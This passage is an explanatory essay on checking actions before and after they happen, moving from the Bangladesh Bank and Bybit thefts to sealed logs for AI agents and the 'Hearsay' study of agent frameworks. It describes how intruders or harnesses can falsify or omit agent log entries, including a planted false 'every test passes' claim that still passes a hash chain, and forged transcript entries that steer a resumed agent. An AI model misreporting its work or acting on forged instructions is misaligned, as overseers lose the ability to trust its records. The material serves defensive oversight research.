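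Bangladesh Bank also had no quick way to see the outside records. According to The Daily Star, Swift and the Fed took weeks to provide the full list of fraudulent requests.

### Swift's Daily Validation Reports

Swift maintained that hackers had broken into its customer's computers, not its network. In April 2016, Swift issued a software update to help banks spot inconsistencies in their local databases. Hackers who control the server can interfere with such a check, and according to BAE Systems, the malware had already disabled an important check within Alliance Access.

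On 20 September, Swift (2016) announced a stronger remedy, Daily Validation Reports, which would start that December. Swift would compile them from its own record of each customer's messages, so an intruder could not change them by altering the customer's database. It would send them "out of band", through a separate channel, to the customer's payments and compliance teams. This was meant to let an independent department check the bank's activity even if hackers or a dishonest operator had falsified the local records.

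The service has two parts. Activity Reports give daily totals by currency, country and counterparty (the other bank involved). Risk Reports list large or unusual payments and new combinations of payer and payee. For example, a compliance officer might see that payments to the Philippines were many times their usual level and that the receiving bank was new.

Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Daily Validation Reports* shows the limits of these reports. The figures are aggregates, which customers can compare with 24-month averages. Somebody has to review them by hand, so Swift considers them most useful for institutions with few transactions. Banks get the reports only if they subscribe, which Swift's security rules do not require. Swift also says customers are "fully responsible" for checking that their payments are correct.

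A report that gives only totals is most likely to miss a modest theft. Suppose Bangladesh Bank had ordered a genuine payment of $6 million to a supplier, and hackers had changed only the account number, choosing another account at the supplier's bank. The totals for the day, the country and the receiving bank would all match what the staff expected. To find the change, somebody would need the individual order and a list of intended payments from a source the hackers had not altered. Swift mentions an alternative, already used by some larger banks, in which it sends copies of the messages themselves to a separate system.

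### Whether a daily report would have saved the money

A crude theft on this scale would have been very easy to see, even for someone reading in a hurry. In the eight months to January 2016, according to Das and Spicer, Bangladesh Bank sent the Fed 285 payment instructions, an average of fewer than two per working day. A report covering the night of 4 February would have shown dozens of orders worth at least $951 million, most of them for one bank in Manila.

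Daily Validation Reports did not yet exist, but even one ready at 09:00 on Friday in Dhaka would have come too late to prevent the payments. The Fed had sent the last of the four nine hours earlier, and according to Bangladesh Bank, transfers on the Fed's payment system are often final when sent.

The report could still have helped to recover the money. At 09:00 in Dhaka it was 11:00 in Manila, where the bank was open, and the first large transfer out of the thieves' accounts was four hours away. Staff in Dhaka would have had to come in on the first day of their weekend, open the report, and telephone the Manila bank themselves, because New York was closed for the night.

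The Manila bank might have heeded a warning. One of its operations managers reported the transfers as suspicious that afternoon, and by early evening the bank had placed a hold on the accounts. Bangladesh Bank alleges that senior managers removed the hold about 45 minutes later. A warning from the owner of the money would have given them a strong reason to leave it in place, but might have done little if people inside the Manila bank were helping the thieves, as the lawsuit alleges.

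The delay after detection was at least as damaging as the delay before it. When staff in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, roughly $58 million was still in the Manila accounts, based on the transfers listed in the lawsuit. It stayed there until the Manila bank reopened on Tuesday. Bangladesh Bank emailed the New York Fed within about an hour of reading the messages, but Fed staff did not see its requests until Monday. A report on Friday morning would have gained about a day, and a working emergency telephone number could have gained the same. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, according to a source who spoke to Das and Spicer.

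A stop request could fail even when it arrived in time. Bangladesh Bank sent stop orders to the Manila bank on Monday, but the money still left on Tuesday. Insurance Journal reports that the Philippine anti-money-laundering agency said a branch manager had allowed withdrawals despite such requests.

The Fed's unanswered questions show how checking before payment differs from checking afterwards. The Fed asked Bangladesh Bank about 30 orders it had not paid and four it had, and got no answer about any of them for more than a day. The delay did not endanger the $850 million in the unpaid orders, because that money stayed in New York. But the $81 million from the four paid orders was already in Manila, where each hour of delay gave the thieves more time.

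To prevent the theft, the Fed would have had to hold unusual orders until someone in Dhaka confirmed them by another route. Doing this for all of the roughly $800 billion in payments the New York Fed handled each day would have been a heavy burden. It would have been much easier for a customer that sent fewer than two orders per working day and had sent none to an individual in the preceding eight months. A retail bank does something similar when it asks a customer to confirm a transfer on a second device before it pays.

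### A true report on a compromised computer

Customers read Daily Validation Reports by logging in to Swift's website. If malware controls the computer they use, it could change the figures on the screen while Swift's own record stayed correct, just as browser malware can hide a payment from a bank customer's account overview.

A bank in Vietnam had faced a similar attack in late 2015. A third-party company managed the bank's connection to Swift and stored a PDF of every message on its own server. Bank staff usually connected to that server remotely and opened the files in the PDF program Foxit Reader. According to the US Department of Justice, hackers set their malware to start whenever an employee tried to open one of these files. If the file contained evidence of a fraudulent message, the malware altered it to hide the message, then opened it in the real Foxit Reader.

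Sending Swift's reports to a separate compliance team reduces this risk, especially if the attacker is a dishonest payments employee. It helps less if both teams use the same network. In Dhaka, the hackers had moved between computers for almost a year before they reached the Swift server, and they could have looked for the compliance team's computers too. A phone or laptop that never connects to the bank's network would be safer for reading the reports.

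The confirmations in Dhaka were printed by standard banking software in a locked room, but they were only as trustworthy as the server that produced them. A retail bank's text message is better evidence because malware on the customer's computer cannot reach the systems that generate it. Swift's reports are better evidence than the printouts for the same reason, provided staff open them on a device the hackers do not control.

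## Bybit, 2025: a separate device that showed something unreadable

On 21 February 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. They signed on hardware devices separate from their computers. Their signatures gave hackers control of an account, and the hackers stole about $1.5 billion from it, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea, which US prosecutors also blame for the Bangladesh Bank theft.

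The printed confirmations in Dhaka came from the hacked machine. Bybit's signers had a better channel, a separate device, but it didn't show what they were about to sign in a form they could read.

### Three signers and one web page

Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Bybit kept its reserves in a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that acts only on instructions signed with several private keys. Bybit's wallet required three signatures, so a thief could not have moved the money with one stolen key. From time to time, the company moved ether from this "cold" wallet to a "hot" wallet that it used for daily business.

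A hardware wallet is a small device that holds a private key, has its own screen, and signs without releasing the key to the computer. It does much the same job as a bank's chipTAN reader.

The signers prepared and shared their transactions on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The first signer entered a transfer on the page and signed it. The page then showed it to the other signers as awaiting their approval.

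The hackers broke into Safe, but apparently not into Bybit. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that they compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February. From there they got into Safe's cloud account. According to a forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), they appear to have replaced a script on Safe's page on 19 February. Bybit (2025) said two outside firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems. The signers had therefore loaded an altered page from the correct web address, probably on uncompromised computers.

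Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the script did:

1. It checked whether the wallet was one of Bybit's. For anyone else, the page worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer had entered.
3. It put the hackers' instruction in place of the transfer and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. Once the signer had approved, it restored the original transfer and attached the new signature to it, so the next signer's page would show the ordinary transfer too.

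The signature in step 4 did not match the transfer that accompanied it, and Safe's server could have detected this by comparing the two. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe added such a check after the theft. The check would not have been a complete defence, because hackers who control the page can also change what it displays.

According to Wiz (2025), the hackers tried to cover their tracks at Safe by clearing the command history and removing their malware. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that they also took the script off Safe's site two minutes after the theft. But the signers' browsers and a public web archive had kept copies of the script, which investigators could use to reconstruct the deception.

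### What the signers approved

Rivas and colleagues compared the altered request with an ordinary transfer of ether. Four fields mattered most.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | Altered request |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract written by the hackers |
| Value | The amount of ether to move | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A coded call to a function named "transfer" |
| Operation | 0 | 1 |

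With operation 0, the wallet sends money or a message to another address. If there is a contract at that address, it runs its own code on its own records. With operation 1, called a delegatecall, the wallet runs the other contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, so that code can change the wallet itself.

Bybit's wallet stored the address of the program that contained its rules, including the three-signature rule. The hackers' "transfer" function had the same name and format as the standard function for sending tokens, but it only overwrote that stored address. To a signer, the encoded call looked like a transfer of zero tokens to some recipient. When the wallet ran it, the "recipient" address replaced the stored one, and the wallet's rules now came from a program with functions for emptying it.

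Ethereum executed the instruction at 14:13:35 UTC. Within three minutes, according to the security firm CertiK, the hackers had begun taking 401,346 ether and about 113,000 related tokens. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, found out half an hour after signing, when his finance chief telephoned. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes the call: "All of the ethereum is gone." The public ledger had recorded everything correctly and anyone could read it, but it showed the change of rules only after it had taken effect.

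### What the devices showed

Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct address on Safe's page. CertiK reports that he also admitted he did not check the transaction data on his hardware wallet before signing. This was not unusual, since bank customers often skip even details they can read. How much he could have learned by checking depended on the device and its settings.

Some devices could display only hashes of a Safe transaction, and signing on that basis is called blind signing. The signer sees one or two 64-character strings and can't tell from them whether the transaction is a harmless transfer or a theft. To check a hash, the signer has to compute the expected one elsewhere, from the transaction they intend, and compare the two.

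Other devices supported EIP-712, a standard for signing structured data, and could list the fields by name. Rivas and colleagues reproduced this display on one such device, the Trezor Model T. A careful signer could have noticed there that the value was 0 although the plan was to move a large amount of ether, that the destination was unfamiliar, and that the operation was 1. Rivas and colleagues think that reviewing these fields could have prevented the theft.

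It would have taken an expert, though. Bybit had signed a similar-looking delegatecall on 14 January to move a different token, so the 1 was not proof of an attack. According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), most users would have found the differences nearly impossible to detect. Even someone who noticed all of them would have had to look up the hackers' contract and read its code to learn that the wallet was about to change its rules, because the screen did not show this.

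### What you see is what you sign

"What you see is what you sign" is the principle that a signature should cover exactly what the signer's display told them. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, calls it the goal for Ethereum. It contains two requirements:

- The display is independent of the system that may be compromised.
- The displayed text fully expresses the effect of the action.

Bybit partly met the requirement of independence. The hackers could not change what the hardware wallets displayed, and the wallets received the actual, altered request. But the only plain-language description of the transaction was on Safe's page, and the signers relied on it. Having three signers didn't help much because all three read the same false page. Requiring three keys protects against a stolen key, but the signers' checks are independent only if each signer has a separate way to find out what the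 transaction does.

Bybit's separate device completely failed the requirement of full expression. A chipTAN reader meets it by showing an account number and an amount, because a credit transfer does very little else. No fixed pair of fields can describe a smart contract, which can do almost anything its code allows.

### Three tool calls on a small screen

An AI agent's tool calls vary just as much. Suppose an independent service sends the principal a short message before each call and waits for approval.

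A payment is the easy case. The message could read "Pay €480.00 to account 5320130007", and the principal could compare it with the plumber's invoice. It leaves out who owns the account and whether the plumber did the work, but it is otherwise nearly complete because the bank's rules limit what the payment can do.

Suppose the agent is about to delete every customer who has ordered nothing since 2023. The message could quote the exact database command and still leave out how many customers it would remove, whether the database would automatically delete their invoices as well, and whether this was the live database or a test copy. "Delete 1,204 customers and 9,310 invoices from the live database" (the figures are invented) would be far more useful. But to write that message, the service must query the database directly. If it takes the figures from a compromised host, they are no more reliable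 than the host's log. The correct figures can also change between the message and the deletion.

A command that downloads a script and runs it is much harder to describe. The message could give the script's name, source and hash, and the user account under which it will run. The principal would then know which file will run but almost nothing about what it will do. It might install a printer driver, copy every document the account can open, or fetch a second script that nobody has hashed. Displaying the full script would help only a principal with the time and skill to read it, and no general method can work out everything a program will do from its text.

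The Bybit signers approved a command very similar to this last one. A delegatecall amounts to "run the code at this address with full power over the wallet", and their devices showed which code would run but not what it would do.

### Readable signing

The main remedy since the theft has been to give hardware wallets something readable to display. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a file, called a descriptor, that specifies how a wallet should display a contract's functions. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, had worked on readable signing since 2021 and formally proposed this format in February 2024, a year before the theft. With a descriptor, the wallet shows a transfer of the digital dollar Tether as "Send", an amount such as "1 USDT" and a recipient, instead of the raw function code and two long numbers.

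On 12 May 2026 a group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched the scheme as Clear Signing. The foundation now looks after the public registry of descriptors. The specification is still marked as a draft, but Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* lists working implementations for Ledger and Trezor devices.

Descriptors cover few contracts. On 7 May 2026, the research firm Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 projects, including Safe, while Sourcify's collection holds more than 28 million contracts with published code. That comparison exaggerates the gap if many of those contracts see little use, but Four Pillars also describes the 44 projects as a small fraction of what people actively use.

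A descriptor also requires users to trust whoever wrote it. Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers may submit well-formed but misleading descriptors that make a dangerous transaction look safe. Even an honest descriptor can produce a misleading sentence if an attacker gives a token a name that includes "to" followed by a trusted recipient. Under a companion standard, auditors can sign a statement that a descriptor matches its contract, and each wallet has its own set of trusted auditors. The auditing firm Cyfrin has published the first such statements. Four Pillars points out that the scheme doesn't pay auditors for this work.

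Four Pillars thinks Clear Signing could have stopped the Bybit theft if the signers had looked at their devices and the devices had described the transaction as replacing the contract's logic. The second condition would have been hard to meet, because the hackers had put their contract on the ledger only three days earlier and no honest person would have written a descriptor for it. A wallet with a descriptor for Safe's own contract could realistically have shown that the transaction was a delegatecall to an unknown contract. A blunt warning about this might have been enough, provided signers didn't see the same warning on harmless transactions every week.

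The description also has to appear on the hardware wallet, since malware can falsify one shown on the computer.

### Simulated effects

A simulation service runs the transaction on a copy of the ledger and reports what would change, without needing a prewritten description of the contract. A correct simulation of the Bybit transaction would have shown the wallet's stored rulebook address changing and no ether moving.

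In a guide last updated in April 2026, Safe now recommends that users compare the transaction shown on its page, in the simulation service Tenderly and on the hardware wallet. They can run the simulation on a separate device. Safe also tells users to check that the operation is 0, and calls a delegatecall "dangerous".

Simulation had already failed in a similar theft in October 2024, when hackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project. Its developers ran Tenderly simulations and the results looked normal, but malware on their computers was sending the hardware wallets a different transaction, which transferred ownership of Radiant's contracts. Simulating on a separate machine is therefore useful only if the simulated transaction is the one the device is about to sign. Comparing hashes can confirm that they match. After the Bybit theft, the technical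 team at Lido, another Ethereum project, built an offline tool that computes the hashes from the intended transaction. Trail of Bits estimates that rigorous cross-checking takes several minutes per transaction and says that few users, if any, do it routinely.

A simulation can also mislead if conditions change after it runs. Four Pillars describes attacks in which the simulation shows the user receiving a payment, and the attacker then changes the contract's stored values just before the user signs. Similarly, a trial run of an agent's database command can become outdated if someone adds records afterward. A downloaded script can be worse, since its author can write it to do nothing harmful in a test environment or to wait a week before doing harm.

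Rivas and colleagues suggest simplifying the action. Bybit mostly needed its wallet to send ether and tokens, but the wallet's contract could also run arbitrary code through a delegatecall. A contract limited to transfers could have produced readable requests, and the attackers' method of replacing the contract's logic would not have worked on it. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. For an agent, the equivalent of a transfer-only contract is a payment tool that accepts only a payee and an amount, in place of a general command line. The principal can then understand the whole action from a short message, but the agent can no longer do any work that needs the command line.

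## Agent Flight Recorder: what sealing a log can prove

Bank customers and the Bybit signers could check each action before it took effect. An agent may make thousands of tool calls in a few hours, so its principal will usually read a record afterwards and want to know whether anyone has changed it.

In September 2026, Laurent Bindschaedler and two colleagues published *Agent Flight Recorder*, which describes a program for sealing an agent's log. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and records in separate fields the call the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. On a healthy host, a principal could use these fields to compare the requested email to the lawyer with the one the tool sent. The fields also make the log easier to search. Searching an ordinary text log for a particular rule check returned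 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one.

### From a single hash to a published root

The recorder starts with a hash chain, in which each event stores the hash of the previous event. Anyone who can write to the log can edit an event and recompute the later hashes, and moving the log to another machine does not fix this. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a permission gateway that keeps a hash-chained log off the agent's host, and warns that a privileged user could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless somebody outside holds its latest hash.

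The recorder then groups the events, for example 100 at a time, and combines their hashes into a Merkle tree. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four events with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

M = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄)),

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings. To prove that event 3 belongs to the group, the operator hands over event 3, h₄ and H(h₁ || h₂), and the checker recomputes M. In a group of 100, seven hashes are enough. An operator can therefore prove that the log contains a particular email without showing anyone the other 99 events.

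The recorder also chains the groups together:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1}).

M_t is the Merkle root of group t, and R_{t−1} is the chained root of the previous group. Group 0, the first, uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier root. If someone deletes a whole group, the next group's chained root no longer matches.

Finally, the recorder publishes R_t on a blockchain, a step called anchoring. R_t is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the events. Nobody on the host can change the published value afterwards, and anyone who receives an event and its tree hashes can check them against it.

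A blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on whom to trust. For internal audits, Agent Flight Recorder describes a hash chain on write-once storage as sufficient. A principal checking only their own agent could have each root sent to their phone. Because the message would be based on the host's own records, it would establish what the log contained at that moment but not whether the log was accurate.

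### What each layer detected

The researchers compared five versions of the logger, starting with a plain text log and adding one layer at a time. A simulated agent produced 10,000 events for each version. The researchers then tampered with the log at ten positions, eight spread through it and two at the last two events. They edited and deleted events, swapped neighbouring ones, and created forks. A fork is a second history with the same beginning, which would let an operator show different logs to different people.

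| Tampering | Plain log, with or without the new fields | Hash chain | Merkle tree added | Published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No version raised a false alarm.

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed the edit or deletion of the last event because no later event contained that event's hash. It would have missed only about one in 10,000 changes made at random positions, but an attacker can choose to change the last event. The Merkle tree detected the change because the root of the final group already covered that event. This may have depended on the log's length, since 10,000 events divide evenly into groups of 100. A log that stopped at event 250 would have 50 events in an unfinished group.

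The results for the chain and the tree can also apply only to an attacker who leaves the other hashes alone, because one who controlled the host could recompute every hash and root stored there and pass both checks. Only roots already sent off the host would expose the change. Similarly, a fork is undetectable without published roots because each version of the history is valid by itself.

Sealing takes very little time. The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds with every layer switched on and about 20 with the plain log. The protection added roughly 27 microseconds. Closing a group took longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. In a replay of 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, the full version added about 14 microseconds per event.

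Publishing is also cheap on one of the less expensive networks built on top of Ethereum. For 100,000 events in groups of 100, the recorder publishes 1,000 roots, at an estimated cost of $2.30 on that network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network, but the dollar amounts depend on assumed fees and an assumed ether price of $2,500.

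Smaller groups cost more and leave fewer events unpublished. At one event per second, a group of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. Groups of 10 would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost to $22.95. Groups of 1,000 would cost $0.23 but leave up to 17 minutes of activity without a published root.

### Replacing the key after every entry

A secret key can protect events that have no published root yet, provided an intruder cannot find the key that sealed them. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked out how to do this in the late 1990s. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a logging machine that an attacker might take over and a trusted machine that is only occasionally in contact with it. Their method works as follows:

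1. The two machines share a secret starting key, A₀.
2. When the logging machine writes entry j, it uses the current key, A_j, to compute a tag over the hash chain up to that entry. As with the code from a bank's card reader, nobody can compute the tag without the key.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: A_{j+1} = H(A_j).
4. It erases A_j.

An intruder who arrives after entry t finds A_{t+1}. They can compute every later key but no earlier one, because nobody can practically run a hash function backwards. They therefore cannot forge entry t or anything before it, a property called forward security. There is a small gap, because an intruder who arrives between steps 2 and 4 finds A_t and can forge entry t. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute all the keys and check all the tags.

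The intruder can still delete entries, but the method makes the deletion detectable. A properly finished log ends with a sealed closing entry. If the intruder removes the last twenty entries, they cannot write a valid closing entry where the log now ends, because the key for that position no longer exists on the machine.

The Agent Flight Recorder does not use such a key for its hash chain, though a designer could add one. A small open-source package for logging agent actions, waxseal, already offers seals of this kind.

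The checking program has to enforce the rule as well. Journald, the standard logging service on most Linux systems, has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012, with a key that changes at fixed intervals. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three flaws present from the start. In the worst, the checking program accepted old entries sealed with a recent key, so an intruder could forge entries for any time in the past. Another let an intruder cut the log short unnoticed. The developers have since adopted fixes for the two most serious.

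Even when sealing works, journald does not protect entries logged in the current key interval. If the key changes every fifteen minutes and an intruder breaks in at 8:35, they find the key for 8:30 to 8:45 and can rewrite everything logged since 8:30.

### A compromise after event 250

Suppose the recorder publishes a root after every 100 events, and an intruder gains full control of the host just after event 250. At event 130, the agent emailed a report to the principal's lawyer. At event 230, it installed a malicious package that let the intruder in. The blockchain already holds R₀, which covers events 1 to 100, and R₁, which covers events 101 to 200.

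If the intruder changes the lawyer's address in event 130, the event's hash changes, and so do M₁ and R₁. The new R₁ does not match the published one, so anyone who checks will detect the change. The same is true of every event from 1 to 200. But if the intruder deletes the only copy of the events, the published roots show only that a log existed, and its contents cannot be recovered from them.

No published root covers events 201 to 250, so the intruder can replace the installation at event 230 with a harmless calendar lookup, recompute the hashes up to event 250, and let the recorder continue. When event 300 completes the group, the recorder computes M₂ from the false history and publishes R₂ = H(M₂ || R₁). Every later check succeeds. The intruder can therefore rewrite the events showing how the break-in happened, which would have been most useful to an investigator.

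A forward-secure key would expose the change, because the host has only A₂₅₁ left and the intruder would need A₂₃₀ to seal the false entry. The trusted machine computes A₂₃₀ from the starting key and finds the tag is wrong. The principal then knows somebody tampered with the log around event 230, but may never learn what the agent did there.

If the host had sent each event to another machine as it occurred, and the intruder could not reach that machine, the principal could read the original event 230 there and identify the package. Schneier and Kelsey write that a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine would make their method unnecessary. The forward-secure key is mainly useful for a host that is often offline, such as a laptop.

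From event 251 on, neither the key nor the copy can ensure that the log is true. The intruder can send the next report to their own address, log the lawyer's address instead, and seal the entry correctly. The recorder will then publish a valid root for the false entry, and the other machine will store an exact copy of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* takes this limit from Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), the journal version of their work. Kelsey later warned on a mailing list that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

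| Events | Published roots only | With a forward-secure key | With a copy on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Changes are detectable, but the content can be lost | The same | Changes are detectable and the content survives |
| 201–250 | The intruder can rewrite them undetected | Changes are detectable, but the content can be lost | The content survives, except for events not yet sent |
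| 251 onward | The intruder decides what they contain | The same | The same |

In practice the principal would not know that the compromise came after event 250. An obvious sign of an attack at event 400 would not show when the compromise began, because a careful intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one, as Schneier and Kelsey point out. The seal on events 1 to 200 shows that nobody has changed them since the recorder published their roots. The principal has to establish by other means whether the host was already compromised when it wrote them.

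Sealing would have done little for Bangladesh Bank. The hackers controlled its Swift server for six days before they sent the fraudulent orders, so even a perfect seal would have protected only entries written before the theft.

### Events still waiting to leave the host

A copy of the log on another machine protects only the events that have already arrived there. Operating systems usually collect log entries in memory before writing or sending them. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that an event on Linux waits 25 to 250 milliseconds before the system logs it. An attacker who gains administrator rights within that time can remove the evidence from memory before the system seals it or sends it to the other machine.

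Designers of secure logs had assumed that an event was safe as soon as it happened. *Faster Yet Safer*, a later paper, concludes that the attack broke every earlier secure logging system for Linux. Paccagnella and colleagues proposed KennyLoggings, which attaches a tag to each event as soon as the operating system creates it, before it enters the queue. An attacker can still delete a waiting event, but the deletion is detectable. They measured a slowdown of 8–11% in programs that generate many log entries.

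*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) points out that KennyLoggings stores its tags in readable form, so an attacker can delete the newest entries, restore an older tag, and make the shortened log look complete. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the stored tags. Heavy load can also destroy evidence without any attacker. In the paper's stress tests, the other logging systems lost 31–98% of their entries, while Nitro lost almost none.

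Other researchers have tried to shorten the delay before log entries are protected. *HardLog* describes a separate audit device and notes that existing systems may take tens of seconds to protect a batch of entries. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, measured delays of one to ten seconds in two widely used loggers on busy machines. A third logger, eAudit, took about 100 milliseconds on a busy machine but close to ten seconds on a quiet one, because entries stayed in the memory of idle processors. Mishra and Sekar's improved version sends entries to a locked-down server and usually keeps the delay between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds.

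By comparison, the three fastest attacks they tested took 8 to 15 milliseconds to gain administrator rights and stop the logger. Their system is usually quick enough, then, but an interrupted network connection would lengthen the delay because entries would pile up on the host.

These measurements concern operating system logs, which can grow by many thousands of entries per second. An agent that makes one tool call per second would rarely have more than one call waiting, but that call might be the one that let the attacker in. A recorder could avoid this by sending each tool call to another machine and waiting for a reply before the tool runs. The pause would be short compared with the time a model takes to respond. The other machine would then hold the model's request even if the tool compromised the host a millisecond later, though it would have no record of what the tool did.

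### Events that never reach the recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The recorder protects the events it receives, but an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. For example, if an agent used one tool call to start a script that then sent twenty emails, the log would contain one correctly sealed event for the tool call and no record of the emails.

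A compromised harness can also withhold an event, which leaves the chain unbroken. The chained roots reveal a missing group of 100 but not an event that never entered a group. Dai and colleagues tested this kind of failure with a harness that wrote a false log, and its hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Zhao and colleagues' *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that sealing a party's own entries, by any method, can never show that it left nothing out.

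An intruder or a dishonest operator can also delay publication, which gives them more time to rewrite recent events. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests monitoring whether the roots appear on schedule. A late root could mean tampering, a network failure, or an agent with little to do.

A seal becomes more useful when the principal also has an outside record. Suppose the mail gateway recorded fourteen emails on Tuesday and the agent's sealed log contains thirteen. If the log weren't sealed, the operator could add the missing email on Wednesday and claim it had always been there. But Tuesday's roots are already published, and the altered log wouldn't match them, so an investigator can still find the discrepancy.

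## Sixteen agent frameworks and a second record kept outside them

A principal who compares the agent's log with a mail gateway's record can find an email that the log omits. Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on whole agent runs in *Hearsay*, posted in September 2026 and extended with further runs in November. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove it. The researchers checked what records existing harnesses keep, measured how much a reader can learn from one of those records, and built a second record outside the harness.

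### No record that an outsider can check

The researchers examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several research harnesses. They looked for a record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written, so a seal that the harness computes over its own log did not count.

None of the sixteen agent frameworks had a second record kept outside the framework. Thirteen either kept no audit log or changed past entries in normal use. The other three, Cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness, kept logs that the harness only adds to. One of these logs had a checksum, but the harness itself computed it.

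The language model Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, repeated the work and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. It gave partial credit to the other, the coding agent aider, but human reviewers sided with Claude's stricter verdict. Human checking was otherwise limited. Two annotators reviewed 33 verdicts about other features of the frameworks and agreed with 26, just under the 80% the researchers had required in advance, so they made no claims about those features. The main finding still seems fairly secure, since the code is public and a single counterexample would refute it.

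Claude Code was not among the sixteen because its source is closed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside Codex and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default*. All three write their transcripts to files that the agent's own tools can change. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three products loaded the entry as a message from the user. An attacker who can edit the transcript can therefore influence what the agent does next. The researchers recommend logging every tool call outside the agent.

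### Missing tool calls in SWE-agent's logs

The second record revealed a fault in SWE-agent that nobody had planted. The framework does not log replies it rejects, such as those with several tool calls. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5, its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

The log was missing 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%). The model had sent 21 of them together with other calls. Another 14 included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and the researchers could not explain the last two. SWE-agent reported the refusals to the model, so the model had information that a later reader of the log did not.

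An automatic comparison flagged 15 of the 28 SWE-agent logs as misleading when the agent used GPT-5.5, 12 when it used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 4 when it used Claude Sonnet 5. An operator who switches models can therefore make the log less complete without changing the harness.

The researchers compared 365 unaltered logs with the second record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The incomplete logs looked as orderly as the rest.

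The refused calls never ran, but the principal may still need to know about them. If a model's reply contained a call to delete a customer database and two harmless calls, SWE-agent would refuse all three, and the principal would find no trace of the attempt.

### A false log with a valid hash chain

The researchers next made a harness falsify its own log. They gave aider a hash chain over the log and modified aider in two ways. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a claim, which the model had never written, that the agent had rerun the tests and that "every test passes".

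The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

### What readers could learn from a log

The researchers built a benchmark from fourteen short programming tasks to test whether a careful reader could notice such falsehoods without a second record. Eight recreated faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that still wrote data. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs in open-source software.

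Five harnesses ran the tasks: aider, Cline, opencode, SWE-agent and the smaller mini-SWE-agent. Each ran every task twice, with a seven-minute limit per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs. GPT-5.5 drove 84, on three of the harnesses.

Three AI models and a panel of human volunteers then read the logs. With each log, readers also received two items recorded by the benchmark itself: the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. The models had to identify the agent's steps and the fault, and judge whether the agent fixed it and whether somebody had altered the log. They also had to quote the passages they relied on.

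| Reader | Named the fault | Share of its quotations it called corroborated | Share that was corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | Not asked | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

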